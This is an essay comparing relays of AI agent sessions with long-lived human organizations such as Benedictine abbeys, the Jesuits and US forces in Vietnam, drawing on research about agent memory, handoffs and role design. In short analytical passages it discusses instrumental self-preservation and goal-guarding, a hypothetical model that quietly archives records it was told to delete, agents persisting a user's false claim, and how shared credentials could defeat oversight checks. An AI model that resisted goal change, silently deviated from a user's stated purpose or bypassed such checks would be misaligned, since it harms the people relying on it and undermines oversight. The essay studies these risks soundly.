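# Organizations that outlive their members as a comparison for chains of AI instances

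## How organizations and chains of AI instances continue

Many organizations outlast all their members. Monasteries, armies, charities and firms lose people to death, retirement or other work, but continue under the same name and often with the same aims. AI systems now carry out long projects in a similar way. A language model can work on a piece of software for days, but a single run often ends sooner, so the work passes through a succession of runs. Each run starts without memory of the earlier ones and depends on the files they left. The AI company Anthropic, in *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, likens this arrangement to engineers working in shifts. Organizations have had centuries to find ways of surviving the loss of their people, and for each of these, a chain of AI runs may have the same thing, a substitute, or nothing equivalent.

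### A program built in five sessions

Suppose a small library asks an AI model for a program to track its loans. Its one firm requirement is that the program delete the record of who borrowed a book when the book is returned, because the library does not want to hold anyone's reading history. The model does the job in five sessions. In the first it sets up a folder, writes the part that stores the catalogue, and leaves a notes file listing what works and what comes next. In the second it reads the notes and adds loans and returns. In the third it discovers that the library's barcode scanner drops the zero at the start of some numbers, writes a correction, and adds a line about this to the notes. In the fourth it adds overdue notices, and in the fifth it tests the whole program and finishes it.

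Each session here is an instance, meaning one run of an AI model, which starts without memory of earlier runs and ends when its task ends or its working memory runs out. All five instances use the same weights, the trained numbers that fix a model's abilities and dispositions, so the fifth instance programs as well as the first. But working on the project does not change the weights, so the fifth instance can learn about the scanner only from the notes.

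For this reason *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends a shared store of decisions and discoveries that every session reads at its start and adds to at its end. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) isolates the effect of such a store in an experiment. The experimenters built a project with two interchangeable modules for checking logins, only one of which the team had approved, and nothing in the code revealed which. One session recorded the decision, and a fresh session then had to choose a module. Without the record, the fresh session chose wrongly every time, and with it, the session always chose correctly. The result was the same for a leading model and for Haiku, a smaller one. The figures are so extreme because the experiment made the answer impossible to work out without the record, which is also why it is useful for showing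 that a more intelligent model still needs the missing fact.

The working memory of an instance is its context window, the limited amount of text it can use at one time. Instructions, opened files and the model's own earlier output all take up room in it. Enlarging the window has limited benefit because models recall less accurately as it fills, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. When the window is nearly full, the software can summarize the earlier material and let the model continue from the shortened history, a process called compaction. Or it can start a fresh instance with an empty window and a document describing the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic needed such fresh starts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be running out of room. The later Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and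 the engineers dropped the fresh starts. How often a project passes to a new instance is therefore partly an engineering decision, which engineers can reverse when a new model behaves differently. Compaction carries some of the same risk as a fresh start, since the model loses any earlier details the summary leaves out.

A handoff is the point at which one member of a chain stops and the next begins from what the first left behind. A relay is the whole succession of members, whether they are instances or people. The harness is the software around the model that starts instances, gives them tools and files, and controls what passes between them. In the library's case, the harness opened the same folder for each new session and told the model to read the notes first. A harness can pass on much more than notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a full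 log of events outside both the harness and the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The model can also go back to old passages that a summary left out. Few human offices keep such a complete record of their work, although an instance can take in only part of the log at a time.

### What stays when people leave

Organizations rely on arrangements that do not depend on any one person. A role is a position with set duties and powers that exists apart from whoever fills it. When a treasurer resigns, for example, the next one takes over the duty to keep the accounts. A routine is a repeated pattern of joint work, such as the steps that turn an order into a delivery. Records are the written traces of past work, from raw logs to summaries. Routines often carry tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down and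 often cannot. Succession, the choosing and preparing of replacements, can therefore pass on knowledge as well as fill vacancies, because a newcomer who works for a while beside experienced colleagues can learn what no document contains.

How the work is divided also matters. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) retells the economist Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts. One assembles each watch in a single sequence and has to start again after every interruption. The other builds small subassemblies that hold together on their own, then joins them. With even a modest chance of interruption, the second method is about four thousand times faster. A handoff between AI instances is an interruption, so a chain of them benefits in the same way from finishing one piece before starting the next.

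AI relays already have something close to an office, in that their duties exist even when nobody is performing them. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) points out that in the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, no standing team survives the end of a session. Saved definition files persist, and the software can use them to create a specialist of a given kind when it next needs one. Such roles can also constrain their holders more tightly than human roles do. Waites built a document-writing system in which one agent, the Critic, judges drafts without seeing the sources behind them. A human reviewer could break that rule, but the Critic has no function for opening the source files, so an instruction to consult them would have no effect.

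### Where an organization keeps its memory

The best-known classification of these arrangements comes from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. By the time of the citation study *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, more than 300 later articles had cited it. Walsh and Ungson defined organizational memory as information from an organization's past that can bear on its present decisions, according to *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010). Walsh and Ungson located this information in five places inside the organization and one outside. The middle column below follows the examples of each place in *A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021* (Florescu and Ispas, 2022).

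| Place | In an organization | In a relay of AI instances |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Members' memories, beliefs and values | Knowledge and dispositions in the weights; no recollection of the project |
| Culture | Shared language, symbols and stories | Common habits from training; local customs only where a file states them |
| Procedures ("transformations") | Rules, processes and systems | Scripts, tests, skill files and the steps built into the harness |
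| Structure | Organizational roles | Saved agent definitions and access rights |
| Physical setting ("ecology") | The layout of the workplace | The layout of folders and the unfinished product itself |
| Outside archives | Former employees, partners, competitors, consultants | Users' memories, public sources and outside records, where the harness gives access |

The largest difference is in the first row. A person who has worked somewhere for ten years has both schooling and experience of the place. Every instance in a relay arrives with the same extensive schooling but no experience of the project. An organization with such staff would never have to worry about the quality of its recruits, but its entire staff would be new to the organization every day.

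Much of the knowledge that keeps a human workplace going is never written down. The Society of American Archivists defines institutional memory as information in employees' recollections, especially the stories that explain why people made certain decisions, and notes that the term usually suggests unrecorded knowledge. *Technology Is Not Enough*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that someone who needs an answer is roughly five times as likely to ask a friend or colleague as to look elsewhere. An AI instance cannot ask a predecessor that has ended. If the predecessor's notes give a decision without the reason, the reason is lost unless it is recorded in a log or a user remembers it.

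The physical setting also stores information, though less obviously, and relays of AI instances make good use of it. Anthropic's engineers observe that a model can infer something about a file's purpose from its name and folder, and can use dates as a hint to what is still relevant. Similarly, the fifth instance working on the half-built library program can learn a good deal about the design from the code alone, even if the notes are poor.

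Walsh and Ungson's list of places where organizations keep memory omits internal archives such as paper files and computer databases, where a chain of AI instances keeps most of its memory. Ackerman and Halverson point out this omission in *Considering an Organization's Memory* and assume it was an oversight. Their more serious complaint is that the 1991 article rests on no empirical studies, so the list is better used as a guide to where to look for memory than as a finding about how much each place holds. Their own evidence comes from 18 months of fieldwork at a company's telephone hotline for personnel questions. In the opening exchanges of one call, the employee who answered used a call-tracking program, a staff list, a benefits database, the telephone system and a scrap of paper. Ackerman and Halverson call these "many small memories" and conclude that her mental work at this stage was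 largely knowing which of them to use.

A relay faces that problem at every handoff, because a note is useless if no later instance opens it. Many agents on OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents, have come to keep similar files, according to *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026): a selective long-term memory, daily logs, notes on tools, and reusable instructions for specific tasks. A person or a process must also keep these files in order. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns, and edits the memories that later agents will receive.

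An AI instance can gain part of its predecessor's competence by reading the files that predecessor left, even if the two are different models. Xie (2026), in *Forage V2*, had AI agents compile a list of Nvidia's desktop graphics cards from the web. After each run the agents wrote down lessons, such as that a certain site blocked automated visitors, and the harness put an index of these lessons into the instructions for the next run. Over six runs with Claude Opus, a stronger model, the collection grew from nothing to 54 entries. Xie then gave the files unchanged to Claude Sonnet, a weaker one. Sonnet's average coverage rose from 93.1% to 98.6% of the estimated total number of products, and its cost fell from $9.40 to $5.13. The evidence is limited to a handful of runs on one main task, and the agents themselves estimated the total used to measure coverage.

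Saved files can also pass errors to later instances. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a test of whether agents that go along with a user's mistaken claim also save it. A second session has access to the files saved in the first, but not to the conversation. The agent may save the claim in a user profile, in general memory or in a reusable procedure, where a later instance will find it without the conversation that would have cast doubt on it.

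### Ability and goal

When its members change, an organization or a chain of instances may keep the ability to do the work, the goal of the work, or both. Suppose that the third instance in the library example had not written down the scanner's fault. The fifth would still know what the program was for, but would be less able to maintain it and might break the correction while tidying the code. Now suppose that the notes mention the scanner, but the fourth instance has shortened the library's wish about reading histories to "keep the loans table small". The fifth instance is fully competent but no longer knows the goal, so it moves the old loans into an archive file. The table is small and every test passes, but the library still holds the reading histories it wanted to be rid of.

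The second failure is harder to notice, since a program that serves a slightly different purpose may not attract attention the way a crash does. Evidence about one kind of continuity also doesn't tell us much about the other. The login experiment and Xie's runs both tested whether later instances knew more or worked better, but gave them no reason to depart from the aim and no opportunity to misread it. A human organization can likewise keep its purpose but forget how to carry it out, or keep its skills but use them for something new.

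The distinction bears on the risks of advanced AI. According to a familiar argument, a system with a distant goal has reason to keep operating, gather resources and prevent others from changing its goal, because these subgoals help with almost any aim. This argument could apply even to instances that end within hours, because short lives alone do not rule out long-run aims or the subgoals that serve them. Members of an organization can jointly pursue a distant goal, building up endowments and defending charters for purposes they will not live to see fulfilled. A given relay may still have no such aim, since its instances might each do the task in front of them and pursue nothing beyond it.

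If a human organization kept its purpose through a complete change of membership, then permanent members are not necessary for that, and a well-documented history may show which mechanisms preserved the purpose instead. Even many such cases would not establish how likely a chain of AI instances is to do the same. Historians disproportionately study organizations that lasted, and AI instances differ from people in ways that could make continuity easier or harder: they share the same weights, but they never work alongside the predecessor whose job they inherit. Waites similarly argues that artificial organizations can show which mechanisms work under controlled conditions, but that field tests are needed to establish how robust those mechanisms are in ordinary use.

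## Benedictine abbeys and the Jesuits: a written rule and trained successors

Some Benedictine monasteries have replaced their entire membership dozens of times over more than a thousand years. They follow the Rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in sixth-century Italy, which has 73 short chapters on prayer, work, food, punishment and government. Because monks are celibate, an abbey has to recruit outsiders and train them as monks.

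### How an abbey replaces its monks

Benedict wanted his monks to hear the Rule often, so that none could plead ignorance. *St. Benedict's Rule for Monasteries* (1948), Leonard Doyle's English translation, has three dates beside each passage, so a community that reads the day's passage hears the whole text three times a year. Some communities still keep this calendar. The Erie Benedictines posted *The Procedure for Receiving Members* (2026), which gives the opening of the chapter on newcomers, on their website on 11 April and 11 August, two of the three dates in Doyle's edition.

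Benedict left much of the Rule's application to the abbot, the head of the house, so knowing the text is not enough. The abbot adjusts the clothing to the climate and decides which monk needs coaxing and which needs scolding. On important business he has to hear the whole community, including its youngest members, before he decides himself. He also has to obey the Rule. Benedict told him to teach by his deeds even more than by words, so a monk learns what the text requires partly by watching a superior apply it.

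Benedict made entry slow on purpose. A man who wants to join has to keep knocking for four or five days and put up with harsh treatment. He then spends a few days in the guest house and moves to the novitiate, the separate quarters where newcomers study, eat and sleep. An older monk watches the novices and judges whether each is truly seeking God. After two months the novice hears the whole Rule and learns that he is free to go if he cannot keep it. He hears it again six months later, and a third time four months after that. If he still wants to stay, he promises to remain in the monastery, to reform his life and to obey. He puts the promise in writing, lays it on the altar and gives up everything he owns. The monks keep the document, along with his old clothes in case he leaves.

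Benedict's Rule does not include a vote on the novice, but modern abbeys have added one. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) describes abbeys where a candidate lives with the monks for a few months, spends a year as a novice, and then takes vows for three years before he can commit himself for life. The full members have to approve him at each stage, and many candidates do not meet the requirements. Philip Lawrence, abbot of the monastery of Christ in the Desert, points out that temporary vows did not exist in Benedict's time or for centuries afterwards. The monks have extended the Rule's one-year trial to more than four years while leaving its text unchanged.

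The members also choose their abbot, so they have a settled way to decide who leads after the founder is gone, which the sociologist Max Weber saw as the great difficulty of groups built around a founder. Benedict wanted them to choose by merit and learning, even if the best man ranked last in the community. He allowed a small group with sounder judgment to prevail over the rest. If a whole community agreed on an abbot who would tolerate its vices, he told the bishop, neighbouring abbots or local Christians to install someone better. Today every full member has an equal vote, and some abbeys limit the abbot's term to 12 years.

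Benedict allowed outsiders to intervene in emergencies, and later generations added regular inspections. Abbeys now belong to regional associations, which send monks from other houses to visit each community every four or five years. The visitors examine the finances and use interviews and questionnaires to learn about discipline, relations between the monks and their superiors, and abuses of authority. These visits help guard against an abbot and his monks enriching themselves together, which elections cannot prevent.

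### How long the abbeys lasted

Rost and colleagues collected data on all 133 Benedictine men's abbeys that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They released the results as a working paper in 2008 and as a journal article in 2010. The abbeys had lasted 604 years on average. For a stricter count, the researchers ignored the years before 1000, because in their view specifically Benedictine monasticism had not yet developed. They also disregarded temporary closures, and counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two foundations. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years.

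| Outcome | Foundations | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 25 | 287 so far |
| Closed by outside forces | 79 | 568 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |
| Failed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Became another kind of religious house | 11 | 313 |
| Failed through loss of control, including hostile takeovers | 9 | 325 |

The last three rows are the internal failures, 40 in total. Internal failure ended about a quarter of all 150 abbeys, the share Rost and colleagues report, and nearly a third of the 125 that have closed.

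The average lifetimes are hard to interpret because most of the outside closures came in two waves, the Reformation of the sixteenth century and the secularization of the early nineteenth, when governments took over church property. An abbey that Bavaria dissolved in 1803 might otherwise have lasted another five centuries or gone bankrupt within ten years. Its age at closure depends mostly on when it was founded and is weak evidence of how well the monks ran it.

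Assigning each closure to a single cause also took some judgment. The monks of Kastl gave up their abbey in 1563 after a period of mismanagement, and the study counts this as a voluntary closure. Politicians closed St. Gall in 1805, but the study counts it as mismanaged because the abbey had refused to give up its special constitutional position. Rost and colleagues concede that the monasteries' excessive wealth or poor reputation may have turned the political climate against them, in which case some of the 79 closures attributed to outside causes had partly internal ones. The stricter count also leaves out 14 early abbeys that had all ended by about 1030, each after less than 300 years. Several had become other kinds of religious house, which the study treats as internal failure, but there are too few of them to change the overall share much.

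The choice of order introduces a more serious bias. The sample covers every Benedictine abbey in its region, including those that failed, but the researchers chose the Benedictines because the order is large and has governed itself for more than a thousand years. Orders that died out may also have had novices, elections and inspections. Without a comparison group, the study cannot separate the effect of these arrangements from that of land, endowments or the Church's protection. Its strongest result is only that an organization can renew its membership for centuries under these arrangements, and that most abbeys in the region did so until someone else closed them.

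Survival is also a poor measure of whether an abbey kept its purpose. An abbey could stay open for 800 years while its monks lived less and less as Benedict had intended.

### Drift under an unchanged text

Benedict was so strict about private property that he told the abbot to search the monks' beds for it, but he did not forbid the monastery to be rich. A novice could give his property to the house instead of to the poor, and noble parents who offered a son could add a donation. A community of hard-working men who ate simply and left no heirs could therefore accumulate wealth for generations, while every monk obeyed the Rule and owned nothing. Since the monks could not divide this wealth among themselves, they had a strong incentive to spend it on a more comfortable life together.

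In 1987, the organization theorist Alfred Kieser wrote the standard account of how ascetic monasteries came to manage wealth. Benedict had valued work as a way to find inner peace. But disciplined work is also productive, especially when it is divided among specialists, as it was in the monasteries. Rost and colleagues, who draw on Kieser, add that it was not uncommon for abbots and even whole monasteries to live in luxury.

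This could happen without any generation rejecting the Rule. A novice learned the text from men who already lived by a particular reading of it, and if that reading was lax, he had little reason to think it unusual. Long training could pass on a bad understanding of the Rule as well as a good one. In the 11 cases in the table where an abbey became another kind of house, the monks turned it into a collegiate church, a community of clergy whose members may own property. Rost and colleagues attribute most of these changes to the leaders' desire for wealth.

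But an unchanged text gave reformers something to appeal to. In 1098 a group of monks left the abbey of Molesme for Cîteaux, where they founded what became the Cistercian order. When critics suspected them of heresy, the Cistercians successfully defended themselves by saying that they wanted to live by Benedict's Rule, which the Church had recognized for centuries, and not by a law of their own making. Klosterland's *A breach of law paves the way* notes the irony that they had to break the Rule to return to it. Benedict did not allow a monk who had made his promises to leave his monastery. The reformers also built a completely new kind of administration, so in some ways they ended up further from sixth-century practice than the abbeys they criticized.

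The reform then restarted the old process. The Cistercians wanted to live by their own manual labor, which meant selling whatever they did not need. They set up trading stations in towns, benefited from duty exemptions, and became successful merchants, as Nagel (2001) describes in *A Conflict between Asceticism and Wealth*.

The extent of the older houses' decline is less certain, because some of the evidence comes from their rivals. Gasper (2015) places the criticism of monastic wealth within the polemics that the new orders of the twelfth century used to set themselves apart from traditional Benedictines. Some historians have stressed how healthy the older communities still were. A large estate also doesn't prove that the monks had lost sight of their purpose. Silber (1993), in *Monasticism and the 'Protestant Ethic'*, argues that comparisons with capitalism give a partial and distorted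 picture of the monastic economy. Private ownership among monks is better evidence of drift, since Benedict explicitly forbade it.

### The Jesuits and their letters

A Benedictine abbey is largely self-governing, so its reading of the Rule can change a good deal before anyone elsewhere objects. The Jesuits, founded in 1540, tried to prevent such changes through central control. This was harder for them than for an abbey because their members did not spend their lives together in one house, and within a few decades they were working across Europe, Asia and the Americas.

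The Jesuit Constitutions follow the course of a member's career, from admission on probation and the dismissal of those who prove unfit, through years of study, to full membership. *Part VIII* deals with keeping scattered members united. It warns against admitting a crowd of people who have not mastered their vices, and requires uniform doctrine and even uniform clothing, as far as local conditions permit. If a man sent on a mission proved weak in obedience, his superiors were to recall him or send him a companion who was stronger in it.

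The same part sets a timetable for letters. The head of each house wrote weekly to the provincial, the superior of the region. Provincials wrote weekly to the superior general in Rome or, if they were in a distant kingdom, monthly, and the general had a reply sent about once a month. Every four months each house also sent a newsletter of edifying events, in Latin and in the local language, so that superiors could circulate copies to other provinces. The house included a list of its members, the names of those who had died or left since the last list, and a short account of each man's qualities. These reports were meant to give the general something like the knowledge an abbot gained by living with his monks.

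Juan de Polanco, secretary to the Jesuits' founder Ignatius of Loyola, wrote in a letter of 1547 that without constant news from everywhere, the leaders would be "in the dark like the blind" and could not tell where their men would do the most good. According to Friedrich's *Governance in the Society of Jesus* (2009), Polanco took merchant firms and Protestant churches as his models. Not all Jesuits were convinced. Nicolás Bobadilla openly showed no interest in Ignatius's letters, and Juan de Mariana later attacked the order's government as overcentralized and bureaucratic. The arrangements often did not achieve what their designers intended.

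The Jesuits took great care over whom they admitted and how they trained them, partly because of distance. Friedrich (2017), in *Government in India and Japan is different from government in Europe*, discusses letters from East Asia by Alessandro Valignano, a loyal Jesuit who nevertheless thought that Europe's system of government did not suit the region. A superior in Japan often had to act before an answer from Rome could arrive, so the order's general depended on the judgment the superior had acquired in training.

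### Successors formed by someone else

Both orders choose their own successors and train them for years, but a relay of AI instances does neither. An outside developer trains the model before the project begins, and each instance starts work without further training. It reads its "rule", the instructions and project files, at the start of every session, which is far more often than any monk hears Benedict's.

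Instances of one model are easy to make uniform because they share the same weights, and an operator can begin every session from the same saved state. The Jesuits used strict selection, common doctrine and constant letters to get men on different continents to act alike, and only partly succeeded. A new instance is also less exposed to the kind of drift that affected the abbeys. A novice absorbed the habits of the older monks he lived with, whereas an instance starts again from its training and picks up a predecessor's lax reading of the rules only if the files convey it.

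Reform is harder for a chain of AI instances than for an abbey, because the instances can revise the files they pass on but not the training of the instances that will read them. Monks who decide that their abbey has become slack can turn away unsuitable candidates, elect a stricter abbot and give the novices a better teacher. In a generation the house will consist of different people. The Cistercians did something like this when they left their abbey to train newcomers in their own reading of the Rule.

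Suppose the model that builds the library's loan program has a slight tendency to hide the records of returned books when it should delete them. One instance might notice the mistake and add a firm warning to the notes. The warning may well work, but the next instance will have the same tendency, which will affect how it interprets the warning. The relay can't train that tendency out of its successors. The developer could do so in a later model, or the library could switch to a different one. Either change would give every later instance a new formation at once, including in ways unrelated to deleting records, and the relay would have no vote on whether to admit them.

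## One-year tours in Vietnam: offices, files and lost experience

American soldiers and advisers in the Vietnam War normally stayed for twelve months, so the people around a newcomer had often been there little longer than he had. A newcomer to a Benedictine abbey, by contrast, lived among men who had known the house for decades. The war shows what can happen to an organization that has permanent positions, written rules and plentiful records, but few members with long experience of the work.

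### Weber's account of the office

The classic account of permanent positions is Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (Weber, 1978), which describes modern administration as a system of offices, each with fixed duties and limited powers. Higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials keep written files and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn.

Weber separated the office from the person in several ways. Officials do not own the money or equipment they work with, or the position itself. Subordinates have to obey them only within the limits of the office. Officials owe loyalty to the purpose of the office, whereas a feudal vassal owed it to a lord. This helps preserve goals as well as skills, because an official's duty stays the same when a new chief takes over.

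Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, adds that the organization appoints officials for their technical qualifications, ideally tested by examination. It pays them a fixed salary, usually with a pension, and promotes them by seniority or achievement. Weber counted the modern army as a bureaucracy of this kind. He was describing a pure type, which real organizations match only in part.

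Many organizations begin without offices. People follow a prophet or a war leader because they believe in his exceptional personal qualities, which Weber called charisma. Such authority cannot last in its original form because it depends on one person. When the leader dies, his followers usually want the community to continue, and his staff also want secure incomes and a normal family life. They therefore have reasons besides the original mission to keep the organization going.

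Weber listed six ways of finding a successor. The followers can search for someone with particular signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama, or rely on an oracle or lots. The old leader can name his heir, or his staff can do so. Authority can also pass through a family. A ritual such as anointing or coronation can also transfer it to someone new, and then it may come to belong to the office. The power to forgive mortal sins, for example, belonged at first to martyrs and ascetics with a personal reputation for holiness, but later to any bishop or priest. From then on the Church needed only validly ordained successors, who are much easier to find than people known for their holiness.

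Weber expected officials to normally hold office for life. The American effort in Vietnam had a hierarchy, files, rules and trained officers, but it replaced most of its people every year.

### Twelve-month tours

Komer worked on the Vietnam War as a senior official in Washington and Saigon. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, a report for the research organization RAND, he asked why the United States had achieved so little despite sending almost 550,000 troops at the peak and spending more than $150 billion (Komer, 1972). One of his answers was a "shocking lack of institutional memory", which he attributed largely to short tours.

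The twelve-month tour followed a peacetime practice of thirteen-month tours in places where soldiers could not bring their families, which the services kept short out of fairness. Nobody chose it as a good way to fight this war. In October 1961 the Office of the Secretary of Defense apparently tried to lengthen the tours of military advisers, from 24 to 30 months for those with families and from 12 to 18 for those without. The Army objected that this was unfair, and won. When draftees began to arrive, a fixed date for going home also seemed important for morale and politics. The services also wanted as many career officers as possible to gain experience in the only war available, which gave them another reason to rotate people. So many officers wanted a combat command that most commands lasted just six months.

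People went home almost as soon as they had learned their jobs. John Vann, one of the best-known American advisers, said of America's twelve years in Vietnam, "We have one year's experience twelve times over." Komer thought the short tours did particular harm to intelligence and the advisory effort, which both depended heavily on knowing local people and places. Some Americans stayed longer or came back for a second or third tour, especially after 1969, but they were exceptions.

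Written records did not make up for the loss. They preserve experience only if a successor has time to read them and some reason to act on them. From 1967 the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office produced a regular report on the war, which Komer considered by far the best running account of it. Senior Defense Department officials came to rely on the report, but commanders in the field largely ignored it. Alain Enthoven, who headed the office, and his co-author Wayne Smith gave several reasons why the command in Saigon did so little analysis of its own. One was that staff officers and commanders had only a year, usually split between two or more jobs, which left them little time to absorb the lessons of the war.

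Attitudes survived the turnover more easily than knowledge did, because a departing adviser could convey his contempt for the French in one conversation, but not what he knew about a district. The Americans tended to dismiss what the French had learned in their own war in Vietnam, because the French had lost. According to an account that Komer quotes, each generation of advisers passed this attitude on to the next. When an American army historian called on the French military attaché in Saigon in 1963, he learned that he was the first American to do so.

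### Routines that officials knew did not fit

Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because many officials understood the problem from early on. SEATO, the regional alliance, called subversion the main threat in its 1957 report. In early 1961 President Kennedy saw a report by Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, who judged that the conflict was essentially a guerrilla war and was going very badly. Since 1955, American policy papers had given prominence to what officials later called pacification, which meant protecting villages, winning their support and breaking up the insurgents' political organization. Yet in 1966 pacification received less than $600 million of the roughly $21 billion that the American and South Vietnamese governments spent on the war.

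Komer argues that each agency kept doing what it already knew how to do. The Army had trained and equipped itself to fight the Soviet Union in Central Europe, so it looked for large enemy units to destroy. Military intelligence concentrated on locating those units and neglected local guerrillas. The State Department treated South Vietnam as a normal sovereign ally even when its government was collapsing. The Navy and Air Force preferred expensive Phantom jets to propeller-driven planes because this got them more Phantoms for their inventories.

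Career incentives had a similar effect. Commanding an American unit was the surest way to get promoted, so after 1965 advisory jobs tended to go to less qualified officers. Officers who argued for alternatives to official policy could expect lower marks in their fitness reports. Brian Jenkins, who also took part in the war, listed the twelve-month tour as just one of ten reasons why the military response did not change.

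Komer does not measure how much each cause contributed, but his evidence supports a rough division.

| Failure | Likely effect of short tours | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers and intelligence officers knew too little about their areas | Large | Advisory work did little for a career |
| Few people studied whether the strategy was working | Moderate | Critics risked their promotion; commanders had no alternative strategy |
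| Pacification got little money | Small | It was no major agency's main job |
| Forces used unsuitable equipment and tactics | Small | The services were preparing for other wars |

Organizations without twelve-month tours had some of the same failures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services in Washington, did almost no independent analysis of the war. South Vietnamese officers had no tour to finish, but they too were reluctant to leave the normal career path for pacification work.

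Pacification also grew from 1967 onwards, while twelve-month tours remained the norm. Mainly, the Americans brought their scattered civilian and military programs under one organization, with more money and staff. Officially, the share of South Vietnamese living in relative security rose from 59% in March 1968 to over 96% at the end of 1971. This figure is weak evidence that the program worked. Even Komer, who had run the American side of it, acknowledges that the count had many flaws and that the enemy's heavy losses in 1968 also helped. The expansion does show that an organization can take up a new routine despite losing most of its people every year, if it gives someone the job of carrying it out.

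Short tours may still have made the bad incentives worse. An officer with six months in command had little reason to begin a slow program whose results would appear under his successor. The report contains no comparison between advisers on long and short tours, which would be the best way to separate the effect of tour length from that of incentives. Komer also thought the weakness of the South Vietnamese government may have been the greatest single obstacle, and longer American tours would have had only a limited effect on that.

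### How following a rule becomes the goal

Goal displacement is the process by which people come to treat a means, such as following a rule, as the end. The sociologist Robert Merton described how this happens to Weber's officials in an essay of 1940. The version in Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, sets out four steps:

1. A bureaucracy needs its officials to act reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules.
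2. The officials come to see the rules as absolute and lose sight of the purposes behind them.
3. They therefore adapt badly to cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The devotion that makes the organization efficient in general makes it inefficient in these cases.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalization bureau held that he had broken this condition by going to Antarctica, although he had gone with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag. Americans had claimed the land where the expedition had its base, but the bureau said it had no authority to treat it as American soil. The rule was presumably meant to test an immigrant's attachment to the country, yet the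 bureau applied it against a man because he had served on an American expedition.

After setting out these steps, Merton asks where the devotion comes from. His first answer is the official's career, in which promotion by seniority, regular pay rises and a pension reward people who conform. Officials adapt their thoughts and feelings to the prospect of these rewards. He also mentions solidarity among colleagues, who defend their shared interests, and pride in mastering a routine. The organization tends to encourage more devotion than it needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires.

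The American strategy in Vietnam was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and the military judged its progress by counting bodies, captured weapons, flights and bombs. Komer quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that bureaucracies "measure success by the degree to which they fulfill their own norms". This resembles Merton's account, but Merton thought that officials attached to a rule seldom fully realize that it no longer works. In Vietnam many people did realize it and carried on anyway, which suggests that incentives can keep a routine going after people stop believing in it.

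### An office made from a prompt

A prompt, the text of an AI instance's instructions, can assign a role much as an office does. In the library project, the harness could start one instance with a prompt that assigns it the role of privacy reviewer and instructs it to reject any change that keeps a borrower's name after a book comes back. Its successor would receive the same prompt and could start work within seconds. A title can affect people too, as the sociologist Lynne Zucker found in laboratory experiments where one participant supposedly held an office. But Weber's offices have powers and limits as well as titles. If the harness lets the privacy reviewer edit the program, an instruction only to review does not remove that power.

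Several designs from 2026 are meant to supply the missing parts. In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) argues that giving model instances corporate titles does not make them an organization. His design enforces two kinds of limit outside the model. Permission determines which files and tools an instance can reach, and privilege determines which decisions it can make for the organization, such as approving a finished product. Both expire when the task ends. Zhu divides the instances into three groups. Operators do the work but cannot approve it. Reviewers can approve or reject changes, but they see a case only when the system opens it. Supervisors can look at almost everything and halt a task, but cannot alter the work.

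The records have similar protections. Operators write only in a temporary workspace, and a reviewer must approve finished products and lessons for future work before they go into permanent storage. The system also keeps a log that no agent can edit. These safeguards work only if every important action goes through the system's checks, so a shared password or an uncontrolled tool could defeat them. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but makes no broad claim about its performance.

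*AuthorityLens* (2026) describes such powers by listing what each participant can do and which binding decisions it can make. This resembles Weber's idea that each office has a defined area of competence. In one version of a banking system, an agent called the Case Handler can make payments directly. In another, the agent has the same title but a much weaker office, because it can only request payments and a separate Payment Reviewer has to approve them.

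A hierarchy also works only if its agents respond to authority. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) tests this response by comparing two teams that differ in a single link. In one team the manager may only comment on the worker's output, while in the other the worker has an obligation to follow the manager's directive. The terms come from MOISE+, an older language for specifying what each role in a group of software agents must or may do. Weber made a related point about people, arguing that legal authority works only as long as members accept the rules as valid.

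Telling an AI agent in a prompt that it is accountable may not make it take more care. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let users give each agent a standard team role and make at most one agent accountable for the result. In their experiments, the choice of accountable agent mattered only when the work passed through that agent, because the choice then changed which model did the work. The best choice also differed between families of models, and the samples were small.

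*OrgAgent* (2026) proposes organizing AI agents like a company, whereas *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that fixed roles copy a human limitation, because people need retraining when they change jobs but a model can switch from designing a system to analyzing it without any. However, the most autonomous arrangement in the latter study had the lowest quality score, 0.503, compared with 0.724 in a pilot of a more structured arrangement where agents worked in sequence. The study also recommends that only humans control the mission and values. Its argument about switching roles covers only general skills, since an instance new to a project lacks local knowledge, much like a trained officer arriving in Vietnam.

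### Goal displacement without a career

An AI instance has no pension or promotion to protect, and Zhu cautions that human features such as careers, status and morale do not automatically carry over to agents. Part of Merton's process could still affect an instance, because it requires only a member who can see a rule but not the reason for it.

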